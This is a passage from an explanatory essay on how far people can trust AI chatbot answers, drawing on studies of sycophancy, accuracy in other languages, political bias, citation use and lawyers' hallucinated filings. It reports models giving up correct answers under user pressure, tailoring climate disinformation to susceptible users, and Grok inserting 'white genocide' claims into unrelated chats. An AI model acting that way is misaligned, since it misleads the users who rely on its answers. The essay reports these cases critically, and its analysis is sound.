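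Those seven models are all old, and newer ones seem to resist pressure from users better. *Conduct Under Pressure* (Parikh, 2026) tested 60 models from 13 companies in nine scripted scenes. In each, a user made a demand and repeated it over four turns, whatever the model replied. In one scene, a maths teacher insists that 5 × 9 is 54 and grows contemptuous. In another, a parent who has told their child that the teacher is wrong wants to hear that water boils at 100 degrees everywhere. A model failed if it gave up its position at any point.

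Models that scored higher on a public index of capability gave way less often. The rank correlation was −0.64 on the three scenes Parikh used to develop the method and −0.69 on the six added later (−1 would mean the two rankings were exactly opposite). The pattern also held among models from the same company. Perez and colleagues had earlier found that larger models had a stronger tendency to agree. Parikh cannot tell whether capability itself helps or whether companies have improved their training, because the newest models are also the most capable.

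On the six later scenes, Anthropic's models gave way in 7% of conversations, xAI's in 12%, OpenAI's in 38%, Google's in 44% and Meta's in 58%. These figures are weak evidence of how models handle facts, because only the boiling-water scene involves a factual claim. The others involve requests for things like fake customer reviews or encouragement to drop out of nursing school. Parikh also chose scenes on which models disagreed, and most of the difference comes from a single turn of one scene. In tests using films and novels, which Stuff (2026) describes, Claude again resisted falsehoods best, with Grok and ChatGPT fairly close and Gemini and DeepSeek further behind.

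The UNESCO study and Parikh's are compatible, because Parikh's users mostly repeated themselves, while UNESCO's testers went on to invent evidence. Evidence is a better reason than anger to change an answer, so a model that has learned to keep its answer when a maths teacher shouts at it may still accept a made-up journal article, especially if it cannot look the article up.

A chatbot that has information about a user can adjust its first answer to them, before they raise any objection. The campaign group Global Witness tested this in *AI chatbots share climate disinformation and recommend climate denialists to susceptible personas* (2025). According to The Nerve, answers varied widely with the information a chatbot had about the user, and people who had expressed doubts about vaccines and Covid received climate denial. Grok called people attending the UN climate conference "globalist parasites".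 Users whose answers are adjusted this way get no warning, because they never see the chatbot change its answer.

### Worse answers in other languages

The UNESCO study found that the same models were less accurate in languages with less text online. They averaged 88.6% in English and nearly as much in Spanish, French and Portuguese, but 83.6% in Hindi and Bengali, 81.4% in Urdu and 78.3% in Swahili. A Swahili speaker gets nearly twice as many wrong answers as an English speaker, 21.7 per hundred compared with 11.4. Leona Verdadero, the report's lead author at UNESCO, pointed out that many speakers of the lower-scoring languages live in South Asia and East Africa, where communities are especially vulnerable to climate change.

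Models may also agree with users more readily in some languages than in others. *Investigating the Influence of Language on Sycophantic Behavior of Multilingual LLMs* (2026) found that measures against sycophancy in newer models seemed to work better in English and other widely used languages, while Arabic prompts still drew stronger agreement. A model can give a false answer in Arabic because it does not know the right answer or because it abandons the right answer under pressure from the user. To separate the two, *Disentangling Robustness and Sycophancy in Multilingual LLMs* (2026) first records a model's accuracy in each of six languages without pressure, then has a user challenge the model.

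Spanish has a huge amount of text online, so a gap between answers in English and Spanish is harder to blame on a shortage of material. The Institute for Strategic Dialogue (ISD), which researches disinformation, found a large gap in June 2026. For *Chatbots and the Ballot Box* (de la Fuente, Read and Benzoni, 2026), ISD asked six models 20 questions about voting in each of ten American states, in both English and Spanish, which produced 2,400 answers. For each state, fifteen questions were ordinary ones, such as whether a voter can vote by mail, and five were leading questions built on false or misleading claims.

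The team compiled a complete answer to every ordinary question from official sources. Seven analysts then marked the models' answers, using a language model to help spot omissions. The table shows the share of answers to ordinary questions that were accurate and complete. For Grok, Sonnet and Gemini, the Spanish figure comes from subtracting the published drop.

| Model | English | Spanish |
|---|---|---|
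| GPT-5.5 | 89% | 82% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 84% | under 65% |
| Grok 4.3 | 66% | 56% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 64% | 50% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 63% | 40% |
| Meta's Muse Spark | 61% | 38% |
| All six | 71% | 55% |

Roughly 64% of the decline from English to Spanish came from answers that were correct at their core but incomplete or unclear. Outdated or inaccurate answers also rose, from 12% in English to 18% in Spanish. An incomplete answer could still keep someone from voting, for example by leaving out a deadline or failing to mention that a voter without the right identification can cast a provisional ballot. The Spanish answers were at least as long as the English ones, so a reader could not have guessed from their length that something was missing.

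The gap between English and Spanish may exist partly because models looked things up less often in Spanish. On the leading questions, about 3% of English answers and one in six Spanish answers had no citations. On the ordinary questions, only a third of the answers without citations were complete, and in Spanish, fewer than one in ten were. De la Fuente and colleagues think the model had probably not searched in these cases. If so, developers could close some of the gap without new Spanish training text by making the software search as readily in Spanish as in English.

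The gap almost disappeared on the leading questions. The models refuted the false claims in 91% of English answers and 89% of Spanish ones, and endorsed them in 1% and 2%. Fact-checkers have covered most of these claims at length, which probably helped. But five of the six models failed to refute a vaguer claim about "ballot harvesting" in North Carolina in either language.

ISD picked states with recent rule changes and legal disputes, so these error rates are probably higher than the national average. It had to collect Meta's answers by hand. It also asked each question only once, so small differences between models are unreliable, but a drop that all six models share is much less likely to be due to chance. The models did well on false claims, but nobody argued with their answers, and the UNESCO study suggests that these results could get worse after one objection.

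### Measuring political bias

OpenAI said in *Defining and evaluating political bias in LLMs* (October 2025) that ChatGPT should have no political bias in any direction, and described a test for it. The test used about 500 prompts on 100 topics and scored the answers on five kinds of bias, according to PulseAugur's *OpenAI details progress in reducing political bias in LLMs, including GPT-5*. The prompts ranged from neutral to emotionally charged. OpenAI's summary, which the Civic Tech Field Guide reproduces, describes the models as nearly objective on neutral or slightly slanted prompts and moderately biased on charged ones. The biased answers usually gave a personal opinion, covered one side more fully than the other, or responded to heated language with more of it. The GPT-5 models showed 30% less bias than their predecessors.

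OpenAI also estimated that fewer than 0.01% of ChatGPT's real answers showed signs of political bias. That is a percentage of all answers, including recipes and computer code. If one answer in a hundred concerned politics, 0.01% of all answers would be 1% of the political ones. In every billion answers, 0.01% is 100,000.

Anthropic uses "Paired Prompts" to check whether a model responds differently to requests from opposing political perspectives on the same topic. A tester might ask for one essay in favour of stricter voter ID laws and another against them, then compare the two. If one essay has three developed arguments and the other has one argument and a page of caveats, the model favours a side, even if both contain only true statements. The tester does not need to know the correct view of voter ID to make this comparison, but it will miss a slant that affects both essays equally, such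 as a habit of discussing every policy in terms of its cost.

Both companies were testing their own products. Harrison (2025) describes an outside study from earlier that year, by Andrew Hall, a political economist at Stanford, and two co-authors, that asked the public about popular models' answers on contentious topics. Both Republicans and Democrats perceived a left-leaning slant, which makes the result hard to dismiss as a partisan complaint. But people may perceive slant in a fair answer because of its vocabulary or because they dislike a fact in it. The models were also more than a year and a half older than today's.

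Later outside tests have measured different things and reached mixed results. Forum AI's review failed more than half of chatbots' election answers for bias or poor sourcing alone. ISD found no tendency to cite partisan sources in any of the six models it tested. On ordinary voting questions, 60% of the citations went to government sites and 25% to civic non-profits. These results are compatible, because a model can cite an election office and still frame a dispute unfairly. The questions also differed, and an answer about a registration deadline leaves less room for slant than one about election policy.

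### When one side is wrong on the facts

A test that rewards equal treatment of opposing views can penalise accuracy. Suppose a tester asks a model to argue that carbon dioxide is the main driver of climate change, and then to argue that it is not. An accurate model will write the first essay, and either add warnings to the second or decline to write it. The test would mark the model as biased, but a developer who trained away the difference would be teaching it to mislead people.

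In 2025, Grok, the chatbot from Elon Musk's company xAI, gave mainstream findings on global warming and then set them against the claims of people who play down the risk, according to Scientific American's *Elon Musk’s Grok Chatbot Has Started Reciting Climate Denial Talking Points*. It told a reporter that climate change was a serious threat, but that its immediacy "depends on perspective, geography, and timeframe". The Daily Climate's *Elon Musk’s AI chatbot downplays climate risks, boosting fringe views* reports that Grok's developers acknowledged adjusting it to appear more "politically neutral".

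The sentence about perspective has some truth to it, since rising seas do threaten Bangladesh sooner than Switzerland. But the format gave a well-supported finding and a discredited one the same standing, so a reader who knew nothing about the subject would have concluded that scientists were split.

The obvious remedy is to separate facts from values. A model should report the evidence on how much the planet has warmed, even if one party dislikes it. Equal treatment makes sense for questions of values, such as how much today's taxpayers should give up for people born in 2100. Many political questions involve both. The debate over voter ID laws, for example, includes the factual question of whether they reduce turnout, on which researchers can disagree, and the value question of whether more public confidence would justify a small reduction. Someone still has to decide which questions are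 factual, and a company could present a factual claim it finds inconvenient as a matter of opinion. Outside testers should therefore examine those decisions too.

### What a company can change

In May 2025, Grok began telling users about an alleged "white genocide" in South Africa, even when they had asked about something else, such as the television company HBO. DW's *Fact check* (2025) notes that there is no proof of the allegation, and that President Trump had made it too when his administration brought white South Africans to the United States as refugees. Grok's maker, xAI, blamed an "unauthorized modification" and said it had investigated thoroughly.

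The same topic appeared in unrelated conversations, which suggests a change that applied to all of them rather than an ordinary hallucination. A model that has learned a false claim from its training text will usually repeat it when someone asks about that subject, not in a conversation about television. xAI's explanation fits this pattern. Under that explanation, a single modification, which the company says it had not approved, altered what a chatbot told the public about a current political dispute.

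Users noticed the change because it was so clumsy. An instruction to mention South Africa only when somebody asked about refugees, or to leave something out, would have been much harder to detect. The adjustment for "neutrality" is the more worrying of the two cases because it was harder to notice. Grok stayed on the subject, answered politely and included the mainstream findings.

Commercial interests could also influence answers. ISD looked at which social media sites the models cited when answering leading questions. YouTube, which Google owns, made up 77% of Gemini's social media citations, and Facebook and Instagram made up 99% of those from Meta's Muse Spark. The preference mattered more for Muse Spark, because a fifth of all its citations on these questions were to social media. Both preferences may be favouritism, but Meta's software may also have easier access to Meta's sites, and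 YouTube is an obvious place to look for video. Grok never cited X, even though both belong to the same business empire. Muse Spark's answers that cited social media were inaccurate about as often as its other answers, so ISD's test gives no sign that the preference made them less accurate.

### Which sources a model believes

When two pages disagree about an airport's liquid limit, the model has to favour one of them. Guan (2026), in *Whom to Trust About the Unseen*, examined how six models judge a speaker's credibility. The first experiment attributed obscure New Age statements, such as one about exploring the cosmos as "an interface between faith and empathy", to either a particle physicist or a spiritual leader. In the original study, people in 24 countries rated the statements as more credible when they were attributed to the physicist (4.34 on a scale from 1 to 7) than to the spiritual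 leader (3.69).

The models did not share this preference. Guan had each model answer both as itself and in the role of a particular human participant. In ten of the twelve combinations the model rated the spiritual leader higher, and in the other two the speakers tied. Guan then replaced the New Age vocabulary with words from physics, such as "entropy" and "decoherence", while keeping the statements meaningless. This time the physicist got the higher rating in ten of the twelve. The models apparently judged whether the words suited the speaker. Each set had only two statements, so other wording might give different results. Still, the finding is a reason to be careful with AI answers about health or money, where nonsense often uses the right vocabulary and comes from someone with the right job title.

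Another experiment gave the models the track records of two villagers, Oren and Teo, who had each forecast a river's level for twenty weeks. One was right 18 times and the other 10 times. All six models rated the better forecaster's next prediction as more credible, by 15 to 41 points on a 100-point scale. Five of them also rated that villager as more credible on the natural causes of local events, such as whether goat pens had caused a fever, but hardly more credible on explanations involving spirits. If the better forecaster claimed to get the forecasts from a river spirit, the models rated even the natural explanations as less credible.

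Models can use evidence about a source's reliability, but they seldom have it in ordinary use. A chatbot comparing an airport's website with a travel blog does not see how often each has been right, so it has to go by names, tone and whatever its training text suggested. Guan cites work by Ashkinaze and colleagues that distinguishes between a model misjudging how reliable a source is and a model judging it correctly but failing to act on that judgement. A table of reliable outlets would help only with the first mistake.

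### One slant and many readers

Every source has a slant, including newspapers and experts, but a model's slant is easier to measure. In an afternoon, a tester can ask a model the same question a thousand times, in two languages and from two political positions, without earlier attempts affecting the answers. Nobody could test a columnist this way, because the columnist would remember the earlier questions.

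A company can also correct a model for all its users at once, as OpenAI did when it withdrew the flattering version of GPT-4o. In October 2026, four months after ISD collected its answers, OpenAI announced in *Election information and safeguards in 2026* (2026) that ChatGPT now included voting information from Democracy Works, a group that compiles it with election officials, for American users in every language. ISD had found outdated rules and missing deadlines, and a maintained source is a sensible remedy for both. ISD could repeat its questions to see how much the gap between English and Spanish has narrowed, which no one could do for the advice that millions of relatives and neighbours give one another.

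But a correction can make matters worse, as Grok's adjustment did, and the company decides whether to make one. An error also matters more when more people rely on the same model. According to de la Fuente and colleagues, about a quarter of American adults use chatbots daily, and 60% report reading AI summaries in search results. Suppose 100,000 voters want to know whether they can return a neighbour's ballot. If they ask a thousand different advisers, each with an independent 5% chance of being wrong, about 5,000 voters will get a false answer, and they may well discover it by comparing notes with friends who asked someone else. If they all ask one model that has a 5% chance of being wrong and gives everybody the same answer, there is a 95% chance that nobody is misled and a 5% chance that all 100,000 are. The average number of voters misled is the same, but only the shared error is likely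 to change the result of an election, and voters would not discover it by comparing notes.

Real chatbots do not give everyone the same answer, which limits this danger but makes slant harder to detect. Critics can read what a newspaper prints, but a chatbot's answers are private, and the Global Witness test suggests that they can depend on what the chatbot knows about the user. ISD used accounts and connections with no history, as careful testers usually do, so its results describe the answers a new user would get. A voter who has spent months telling a chatbot that elections are rigged may get different answers, and neither the voter nor the testers will see the other's.

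## Whether people notice when an answer is wrong

A research group like ISD can compare 2,400 answers and find that the Spanish ones leave things out, but a voter has to decide whether to believe a single answer. All three views of trust assume that people make such decisions reasonably well. A track record protects users only if they notice when their question falls outside it, and Sparrow and Flenady hold that people can learn from a machine only if they take responsibility for what they conclude. Outside checks often begin with a complaint from someone who spotted the mistake. The German publisher and doctor who took Google to court knew that its statements were false because the statements were about them, an advantage few users have.

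### How many people trust the answers

The Reuters Institute's *Generative AI and News Report 2026* (2026) draws on a survey in Argentina, Australia, Denmark, Finland, France, Japan, Norway, Britain and the United States. The pollster YouGov questioned about 2,000 people online in each country between 14 August and 28 September, according to a summary by Giglietto (2026). The samples match each population on age, gender, region, education and political leaning but are not random, so the report treats differences of two percentage points or less as meaningless.

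In the six countries with earlier data, 51% of people now use a system such as ChatGPT every week, up from 34% in 2025. Felix Simon, who co-wrote the report, adds in *AI is becoming an information gateway* (2026) that 57% had seen an AI-generated answer in search results during the previous week. Among people who had used AI to answer factual questions, 75% trusted the answers, compared with 76% for advice and 72% for news.

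People who distrust chatbots tend to avoid them, which makes high trust among users less alarming. The Reuters Institute's *Emerging uses of AI chatbots for news* (2026), which draws on a separate survey in more countries, found that 44% of chatbot users trusted news from chatbots, compared with 17% of non-users. Trust may also be deserved. If a system is right 95% of the time on the questions someone asks, that person should usually believe it.

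The main worry is overreliance, which means accepting an AI answer when the evidence available to the user should have led them to reject or check it. Surveys of trust can't measure this because they don't establish which trusted answers were wrong or whether the user could have known.

Reliability is not the main reason people use AI. When asked why they use it, 64% chose faster and easier answers, 56% chose being able to converse with it, and only 21% said that it gave them more reliable information than other sources. Someone who chose AI for speed has probably not compared its reliability with that of other sources.

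Knowing more about AI seems to make people slightly warier of it. The survey tested AI literacy using true-or-false statements drawn from a set of 52. Among people equally aware of AI systems, those who scored higher used and trusted the systems a little less, which Giglietto's summary attributes to knowledge of AI's limitations.

A general warning can make people warier without making them better at spotting errors. If a user receives a thousand answers, 900 of them right, and the warning makes her reject one in ten at random, she loses 90 right answers and avoids only 10 wrong ones. She would do much better to learn which answers to doubt. Full Fact found that chatbots often give outdated figures or apply one nation's rules to the whole UK, so teaching people about those two mistakes should help more than reminding them that AI can be wrong.

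### How often people open the links

Estimates of how often people follow a chatbot's links range from 4% to 42%, mostly because researchers put different questions to different groups.

The Reuters Institute asked people in 27 markets how often they click through to the original news. Only 4% of all respondents said they always or often did so from a chatbot, compared with 19% from a search engine and 17% from social media. But only 9% used chatbots for news at all, and 42% of those who did said they always or often clicked through, according to *Publishing trends for 2026* (Tobitt, 2026). The gap between 4% and 19% is therefore not evidence that chatbot users are lazier than search engine users.

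The Reuters Institute's *Generative AI and news report 2025* (2025) found that half of the people who had seen AI answers in search results trusted them. Of the same group, 33% always or often clicked on the links, 37% sometimes did, and 28% rarely or never did.

In a British study by the polling company Ipsos for AOP, a publishers' association, 26% of ChatGPT users said they would click on at least one media link in a response, compared with 34% for a Google search with an AI Overview and 37% for Google's AI Mode (Reeves, 2026, *Unreliable AI answers are 'good enough' for most users of platforms*). The ChatGPT figure is often repeated as "one in four".

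| Who answered | What they said | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Everyone in 27 markets | They always or often click through from a chatbot to the original news | 4% |
| People who use chatbots for news | The same | 42% |
| People who had seen AI answers in search results | They always or often click on the links | 33% |
| ChatGPT users in Britain | They would click on at least one media link in a response | 26% |

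The 42% and the 26% are compatible because the first describes a habit among people unusually interested in news, while the second describes what a broader group of users say they would do. The British figure also concerns links to media companies, which lose income when readers don't visit. A traveller can check the answer about shampoo better by opening Heathrow's website than by reading a newspaper article.

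All of these figures are self-reported. The Reuters Institute warns that people misremember their behavior and tend to give answers that make them look good. Opening a page is also only the first step in checking an answer. If 42% of users open the link, half of those find the relevant passage, and four in five of those notice that it does not support the answer, about 17% of users will catch the error.

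Doubt prompts some people to check. Chatbot users who click through are more likely than users of search engines or social media to say they want to verify the news or find out more about its source, and less likely to say they want more detail (51%, against 59% for search and 60% for social media). This is encouraging, but it helps only when an answer arouses suspicion.

A familiar name can remove that suspicion. In the same Ipsos study, which surveyed 1,000 people, trust in an AI answer closely followed trust in the media brand it cited. Reeves (2026), in *AI answers only as trusted as the newsbrands they cite*, gives these figures:

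| Opinion of the cited source | Trust in the AI answer |
|---|---|
| Completely trusted | More than 90% |
| Neither trusted nor distrusted | About 25% |
| Completely distrusted | About 10% |

A claim is more believable if a good newspaper made it, but readers who don't open the link don't know whether it did. The HalluHard tests showed that real sources often don't support the claims attached to them. The better the source's reputation, the more misleading such a citation could be. Ipsos did not test this directly by showing people citations that don't support the answer and seeing who notices. Some of the correlation may also exist because people who are trusting in general trust both the newspaper and the chatbot.

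Among people who use chatbots for news, 33% have asked one to assess how reliable a news source is. A chatbot may know a lot about a well-known newspaper, but in Guan's experiments, models judged meaningless statements partly by whether the vocabulary suited the speaker.

### Lawyers who filed invented cases

Lawyers should be among the people most likely to notice a false answer. They can look up any case in a legal database, they are responsible for what they file, and their opponents have good reason to look for mistakes.

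Some people miss errors in AI answers even after a warning. *Courts cracking down on error-strewn AI-assisted legal briefs* (2026) describes an American lawyer whose law clerk found fabricated quotes in the first draft of a brief. The lawyer asked Claude to correct the errors, believed the result was accurate, and submitted it without review. The brief still attributed seven quotes to earlier rulings that either did not contain them or said something different. In an order dated 18 May, the judge fined him $1,000 and ordered him to take a three-hour course on using AI in legal work. The judge wrote that lawyers could no longer plead ignorance of AI's risks.

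This is a clear case of overreliance. The clerk had shown the lawyer that the draft contained fabrications, and the lawyer could have compared each quote with the ruling cited for it. He seems to have assumed that because the draft had been corrected, it had also been checked.

The lawyers in the 2023 ChatGPT case also went back to the tool that had misled them. ChatGPT had invented at least six court decisions. When the court and the opposing side questioned them, the lawyers submitted what looked like copies, which ChatGPT had also written. The judge imposed a $5,000 penalty on the two lawyers and their firm, and made them write to every judge named on a fabricated opinion.

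Damien Charlotin's *AI Hallucination Cases* is a public list of court decisions involving material of this kind, most often invented citations. The list held an estimated 712 decisions at the end of 2025, according to Bloomberg Government's *AI-Faked Cases Become Core Issue Irritating Overworked Judges* (2025), and 2,334 by 23 November 2026, according to Robert's *Meet the researcher tracking hallucinations in legal filings* (2026).

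Vaquill (2026), a company that sells legal data, analysed the list in October, when 1,492 of its 2,184 cases came from the United States. Of the American cases, 885 involved people representing themselves and 587 involved lawyers. The lawyers' cases are more surprising, because someone without a lawyer may not know how to look up a case. Of the cases involving lawyers, four date from 2023, 14 from 2024, 207 from 2025 and 361 from roughly the first nine months of 2026.

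Banning ChatGPT would not have prevented all of these cases. Courts usually did not establish which tool the lawyer used, but roughly 30 to 40 of the 587 entries name a product made for lawyers. In one such case, a federal appeals court warned that the risk of errors remains even with tools from "trusted legal technology providers". Lawyers can be less careful about checking an answer when it comes from a reputable supplier, just as readers can be when a citation names a reputable newspaper.

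People can also rely on AI without setting out to use it. In November 2026 the Guardian reported that a senior English prosecutor had cited an invented case in the High Court. According to the blog post *AI ‘hallucinations’ in court?* (guestposter, 2026), the newspaper understood that the reference came from an AI response that appeared during a web search. Two judges called the prosecutor's explanation "unsatisfactory".

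### What the count leaves out

Charlotin's list cannot show what share of false answers lawyers notice. Judges have no reason to write about an invented case if a lawyer deletes it before filing or if nobody notices it, so the list contains only errors that the filer missed and someone else caught.

The count could be the same whether lawyers were excellent checkers or poor ones. If chatbots gave lawyers 10,000 invented cases, the lawyers caught 99% of them, and the courts caught the rest, there would be 100 entries. There would also be 100 if chatbots gave lawyers 1,000 invented cases, the lawyers caught half, and the courts caught a fifth of the remaining 500.

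Not every entry records a failure to notice an error. One Colorado lawyer found the problem before a hearing but did not tell the judge, and then falsely blamed an intern. He was suspended for a year and a day, of which he had to serve 90 days. The list also includes warnings, and Vaquill found that only 116 of the 587 American entries involving lawyers recorded a professional sanction.

The number of new cases may be falling. Charlotin recorded 462 in the first quarter of 2026, 435 in the second and 376 in the third. By late November, more than halfway through the fourth quarter, he had recorded 117. Cases discovered later could raise the most recent figures. Charlotin credits better AI models and tools for most of the decline. He does not think there are many cases, all things considered.

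Better models probably explain much of it, but the list would also shrink if errors became harder to catch. Web search made them harder to catch in the HalluHard tests, and if something similar happened in legal work, opponents could find the remaining errors only by reading the cited cases.

Software has the same difficulty. Liu, Stammbach and Henderson (2026), in *Who Checks the Citations?*, inserted errors into 1,300 short excerpts from legal briefs and asked AI models to find them. Princeton CITP's *Can AI reduce burdens on courts by automatically verifying citations?* reports that GPT-5, when it could search legal databases and the web, caught every nonexistent case but only 84% of the passages that misrepresented a real case and 83% of the misquotations. These figures don't show whether it also flagged sound citations by mistake.

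The legal writer Bryan Garner points out in *Bryan Garner on Words* that no bar association survey tracks how carefully lawyers now check their citations, and that firms have little reason to publicise a change in their habits.

### Whether people do better with human sources

Lawyers also made citation errors before they had chatbots. Benjamin Sobel, Brandon Liu and Sunoo Park examined millions of legal filings from 2015 to 2025 and found that roughly 6% of citations were defective each year, with no spike after generative AI arrived (abstract reproduced in Legal Theory Blog, *Sobel, Liu & Park on Hallucinated Legal Citations*, 2026). The Princeton researchers' software also found more than ten citation errors that human authors had missed in appeal briefs written before language models existed.

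These findings count against the idea that people used to check everything, but they do not show that invented cases are rare or harmless. At the usual rate of 6%, a million filings with ten citations each would contain 600,000 defective citations. Adding 10,000 invented cases would raise the rate only to 6.1%, an increase few studies could detect. Sobel and his colleagues say that hallucinations are remarkably hard to tell from human errors on a large scale.

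A citation with a mistake in it can still lead the reader to the right case. If a lawyer gets the year wrong, the judge can usually find the case anyway, but no one can find a case that does not exist. Sobel and his colleagues argue that courts should not treat an error differently because AI produced it. That is sensible for a judge, since the harm to the other side is the same. A lawyer reviewing a draft should still care whether AI wrote it, because a wrong page number from a colleague is much less likely than one from an AI to mean that the whole case and its quotations are made up.

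The surveys don't show whether people click a chatbot's links when a mistake would matter, so low click rates are not by themselves evidence of overreliance. Most of us never check what a pharmacist or a newspaper tells us, and nobody calls this overreliance when the source is good or little depends on the answer. A traveller who opens a chatbot's links only when a mistake would cause her trouble might tell a pollster that she "sometimes" or "rarely" clicks, but she would be using her time better than someone who opens every link about film trivia.

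The court cases suggest that high stakes alone do not make everyone check. Lawyers know that a false statement in a brief could harm their client, bring a fine and damage their reputation, yet several hundred have filed false material. Other users may not know what is at stake. Saturn found that chatbots' financial answers often leave something out. If someone asks about moving a pension and the reply omits a deadline, they will probably think the matter can wait and see no reason to check the answer.

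## How to check an AI-generated claim before relying on it

Someone who checks an answer only when it looks wrong will miss the mistakes that look right, such as pension advice that leaves out a deadline. The possible cost of a mistake is a better guide. If p is the chance that a claim is wrong, L is the loss from acting on it if it is wrong, and c is the cost of checking, a check is worth making when

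p × L > c

Suppose a traveller values her time at £12 an hour and needs three minutes to find the liquid limit on Heathrow's website. The check takes 60p worth of her time, and the shampoo she could lose cost £4. If the chatbot is wrong 5% of the time, her average loss from not checking is 20p, so the check isn't worthwhile. But a chatbot with that overall error rate could still get 40% of recently changed rules wrong, as in the earlier worked example. If the liquid limit changed recently, her average loss would then be £1.60, and the check would be worthwhile.

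Users seldom know p, but they can divide c by L to find the chance of error above which checking pays.

| Decision | Loss if the claim is wrong | Cost of checking | Check if the chance of error is above |
|---|---|---|---|
| Packing shampoo | £4 | 60p | 15% |
| Packing perfume | £90 | 60p | 0.7% |
| Moving a pension | £5,000 | £12 | 0.24% |

You don't need a precise accuracy figure to decide about the pension, because even the best model in Saturn's test of financial answers failed far more than 0.24% of the time. The rule assumes that a check always catches the error. If it catches only 80% of errors, the benefit is 0.8 × p × L. The rule also uses averages, so it suits small, repeated losses better than a loss that would ruin someone. L should include harm to other people, which is easy to overlook when someone else takes the pills or signs the contract.

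### Splitting a report into claims

Suppose that in the first week of December 2026, the manager of a small medical practice asks an AI research tool whether to go ahead with new encryption for patient records. A large enough quantum computer could break much of today's encryption, including a widely used method called RSA. Nobody has built such a computer yet, but some data that attackers collect now could still do damage if they decrypted it a decade later, according to Martin (2026), in *AI ‘encryption-breaking’ discovery is not a threat, cryptographers say*. The American standards agency NIST has therefore approved replacements, including one called ML-KEM. The tool returns this invented report:

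> Anthropic's AI has found an attack that breaks ML-KEM. A computer has checked the proof, so the result is beyond doubt. The same research also broke RSA. An expert panel reviewed the findings and recommended pausing the move to new encryption. The practice should keep its current system for now.

The sentences about ML-KEM and the proof both link to Anthropic's papers, the one about RSA links to a social media post, and the one about the panel links to the panel's statement. The recommendation has no link. If a wrong decision would cost the practice £20,000 and half a day of checking costs £100, checking is worth the money if the chance of a serious error is above 0.5%.

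The manager should start by splitting the report into individual claims. The opening sentence contains two: that Anthropic's AI found an attack, and that the attack breaks ML-KEM. A sentence can be half true, and a reader who confirms the true half may accept the rest without checking it. The whole report contains eight claims, including the recommendation.

She should then ask which claims the recommendation depends on. It would still hold if the research had come from a company other than Anthropic, but not if ML-KEM were sound and the panel had never recommended a pause. Checking the claims about ML-KEM and the panel first could save her most of the half day.

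### Checking each citation

For each citation, the manager needs to know whether the source exists, supports the claim, is first-hand and is current.

Searching for a source's title usually shows whether it exists. All the sources in the invented report exist, but as the HalluHard results showed, that is only weak evidence that they support the claims.

A user can check whether a source supports a claim by asking the AI tool for the exact words it relied on and searching the source for them. Fan and colleagues also asked models for word-for-word quotations. If the words are not in the source, the tool has misquoted or invented its evidence. If they are, the user should still read the surrounding paragraph, since a genuine quotation can mislead out of context.

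The panel's statement, the Cryptography Incident Review Group's *Initial Assessment of Anthropic’s Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026), contradicts the invented report on both crucial claims. It recommends continuing the move to new encryption, and it says the new attack on ML-KEM would take vastly more computation than the best known attacks, which are themselves far from practical.

Numbers need particular care because they can change when software strips the formatting from a web page. The panel says the attack would need far more than 2¹⁰⁰⁰ quantum operations. Without formatting, 2¹⁰⁰⁰ can become "21000", and an AI tool that read the stripped version might report that the attack needs only 21,000 operations. A reader could catch this mistake by checking the surrounding text, because the panel calls the scale of the attack "galactic" and 21,000 operations is a trivial amount of computing.

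A first-hand source comes from whoever made the discovery, took the measurement or set the rule. The social media post about RSA is not one. Martin reports that rumours, including false claims that RSA had been broken, had built up for two weeks before the papers came out. A cryptographer who had seen the result had already pointed out that it did not concern RSA. First-hand sources can still be biased. Anthropic's papers are the best evidence of what its model found, but the company has an interest in making those discoveries sound important.

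Readers can check whether a source is current by looking at its date and finding out what has happened since. On 1 December, Ryan wrote in *Answering your questions about Anthropic's lattice cryptography results* (2026) that NIST had not yet commented, and advised organisations planning to adopt ML-KEM to watch for further guidance. Four days later, Anthropic and OpenAI (2026) disclosed that they had separately found other weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. These weaknesses are unrelated to Anthropic's papers and do not affect NIST's new standards. The companies said the weaknesses posed no immediate threat to the public, but backed the American government's call to move to the new standards faster.

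A manager who read only the 1 December article would have concluded, correctly, that the practice did not need to abandon its plan. But she would have missed the later statement, available by 5 December, which gave her a reason to speed the plan up. That statement does not name the affected systems, so it does not confirm the rumour about RSA either.

| Claim in the invented report | Result of the check |
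|---|---|
| Anthropic's AI found a new attack | Supported |
| The attack breaks ML-KEM | Contradicted by the panel |
| A computer checked the proof | Supported |
| The result is therefore beyond doubt | True only of the theorems, not of the claim about ML-KEM |
| The same research broke RSA | False |
| An expert panel reviewed the findings | Supported |
| The panel recommended a pause | False, since it recommended continuing |
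| The practice should keep its current system for now | Unsupported |

### Looking for separate confirmation

Reading a cited page carefully does not show whether it is reliable. In *Lateral Reading and the Nature of Expertise* (2019), Wineburg and McGrew watched ten professional fact-checkers, ten historians and 25 Stanford undergraduates evaluate unfamiliar websites. The historians and students tended to stay on a page and judge it by its logo, domain name or list of references. The fact-checkers soon left the page and opened new tabs to find out what others said about the organisation behind it. They read less of the original site and reached better-founded conclusions in less time.

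The manager can do the same by searching for the panel and its members by name before studying the statement. The method is also useful for checking sources a chatbot cites, since a professional-looking page is easy to make.

The next step is to find confirmation that does not rest on the same source. Faisal (2026), in *Anthropic's Claude Found a Theoretical Crack in Post-Quantum Encryption*, also describes the resources the attack requires as "galactic", but he is quoting the independent reviewers. Articles that quote the same reviewers add no support to the panel's estimate, however many there are.

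Ryan's explanation is more useful because it reaches the same conclusion for a different reason. The attack has an advantage only when the degree, a measure of the mathematical structure's size, is extremely large, and the NIST standards use degrees of only 256, 512 or 1,024. The panel instead estimated how much computing the attack would take against the actual standards, with some help from AI models. Both analyses depend on Anthropic's description of the attack, so they could share a mistake about how it works, but their judgments of whether it threatens ML-KEM today are largely independent.

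### Asking the same model again

Repeating a question is quick, but the user should do it in a new session, because the model may build on its earlier answer if that answer is still in the conversation. The wording should be neutral, since a leading question can prompt the model to agree.

Asking a chatbot the same question again works well for catching errors it makes only some of the time. Suppose a chatbot gives a particular wrong answer on 30% of tries. If a user gets that answer and asks twice more, at least one of the new answers will be different 91% of the time. If the chatbot gives the wrong answer on 95% of tries, asking twice more will produce a different answer only about 10% of the time.

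Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues turned this idea into a measurement in *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy* (2024). Their software asks a model the same question several times and groups the answers by meaning, putting two answers together if each implies the other. "Two litres" and "2,000 ml" would therefore count as one answer. In its simplest form, the semantic entropy is

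H = −Σ pᵢ log₂ pᵢ

where pᵢ is the share of answers in group i. If ten answers all mean the same thing, H is 0. If six give two litres, three give 100 ml and one gives a litre, H is about 1.3. If all ten differ, H is 3.3.

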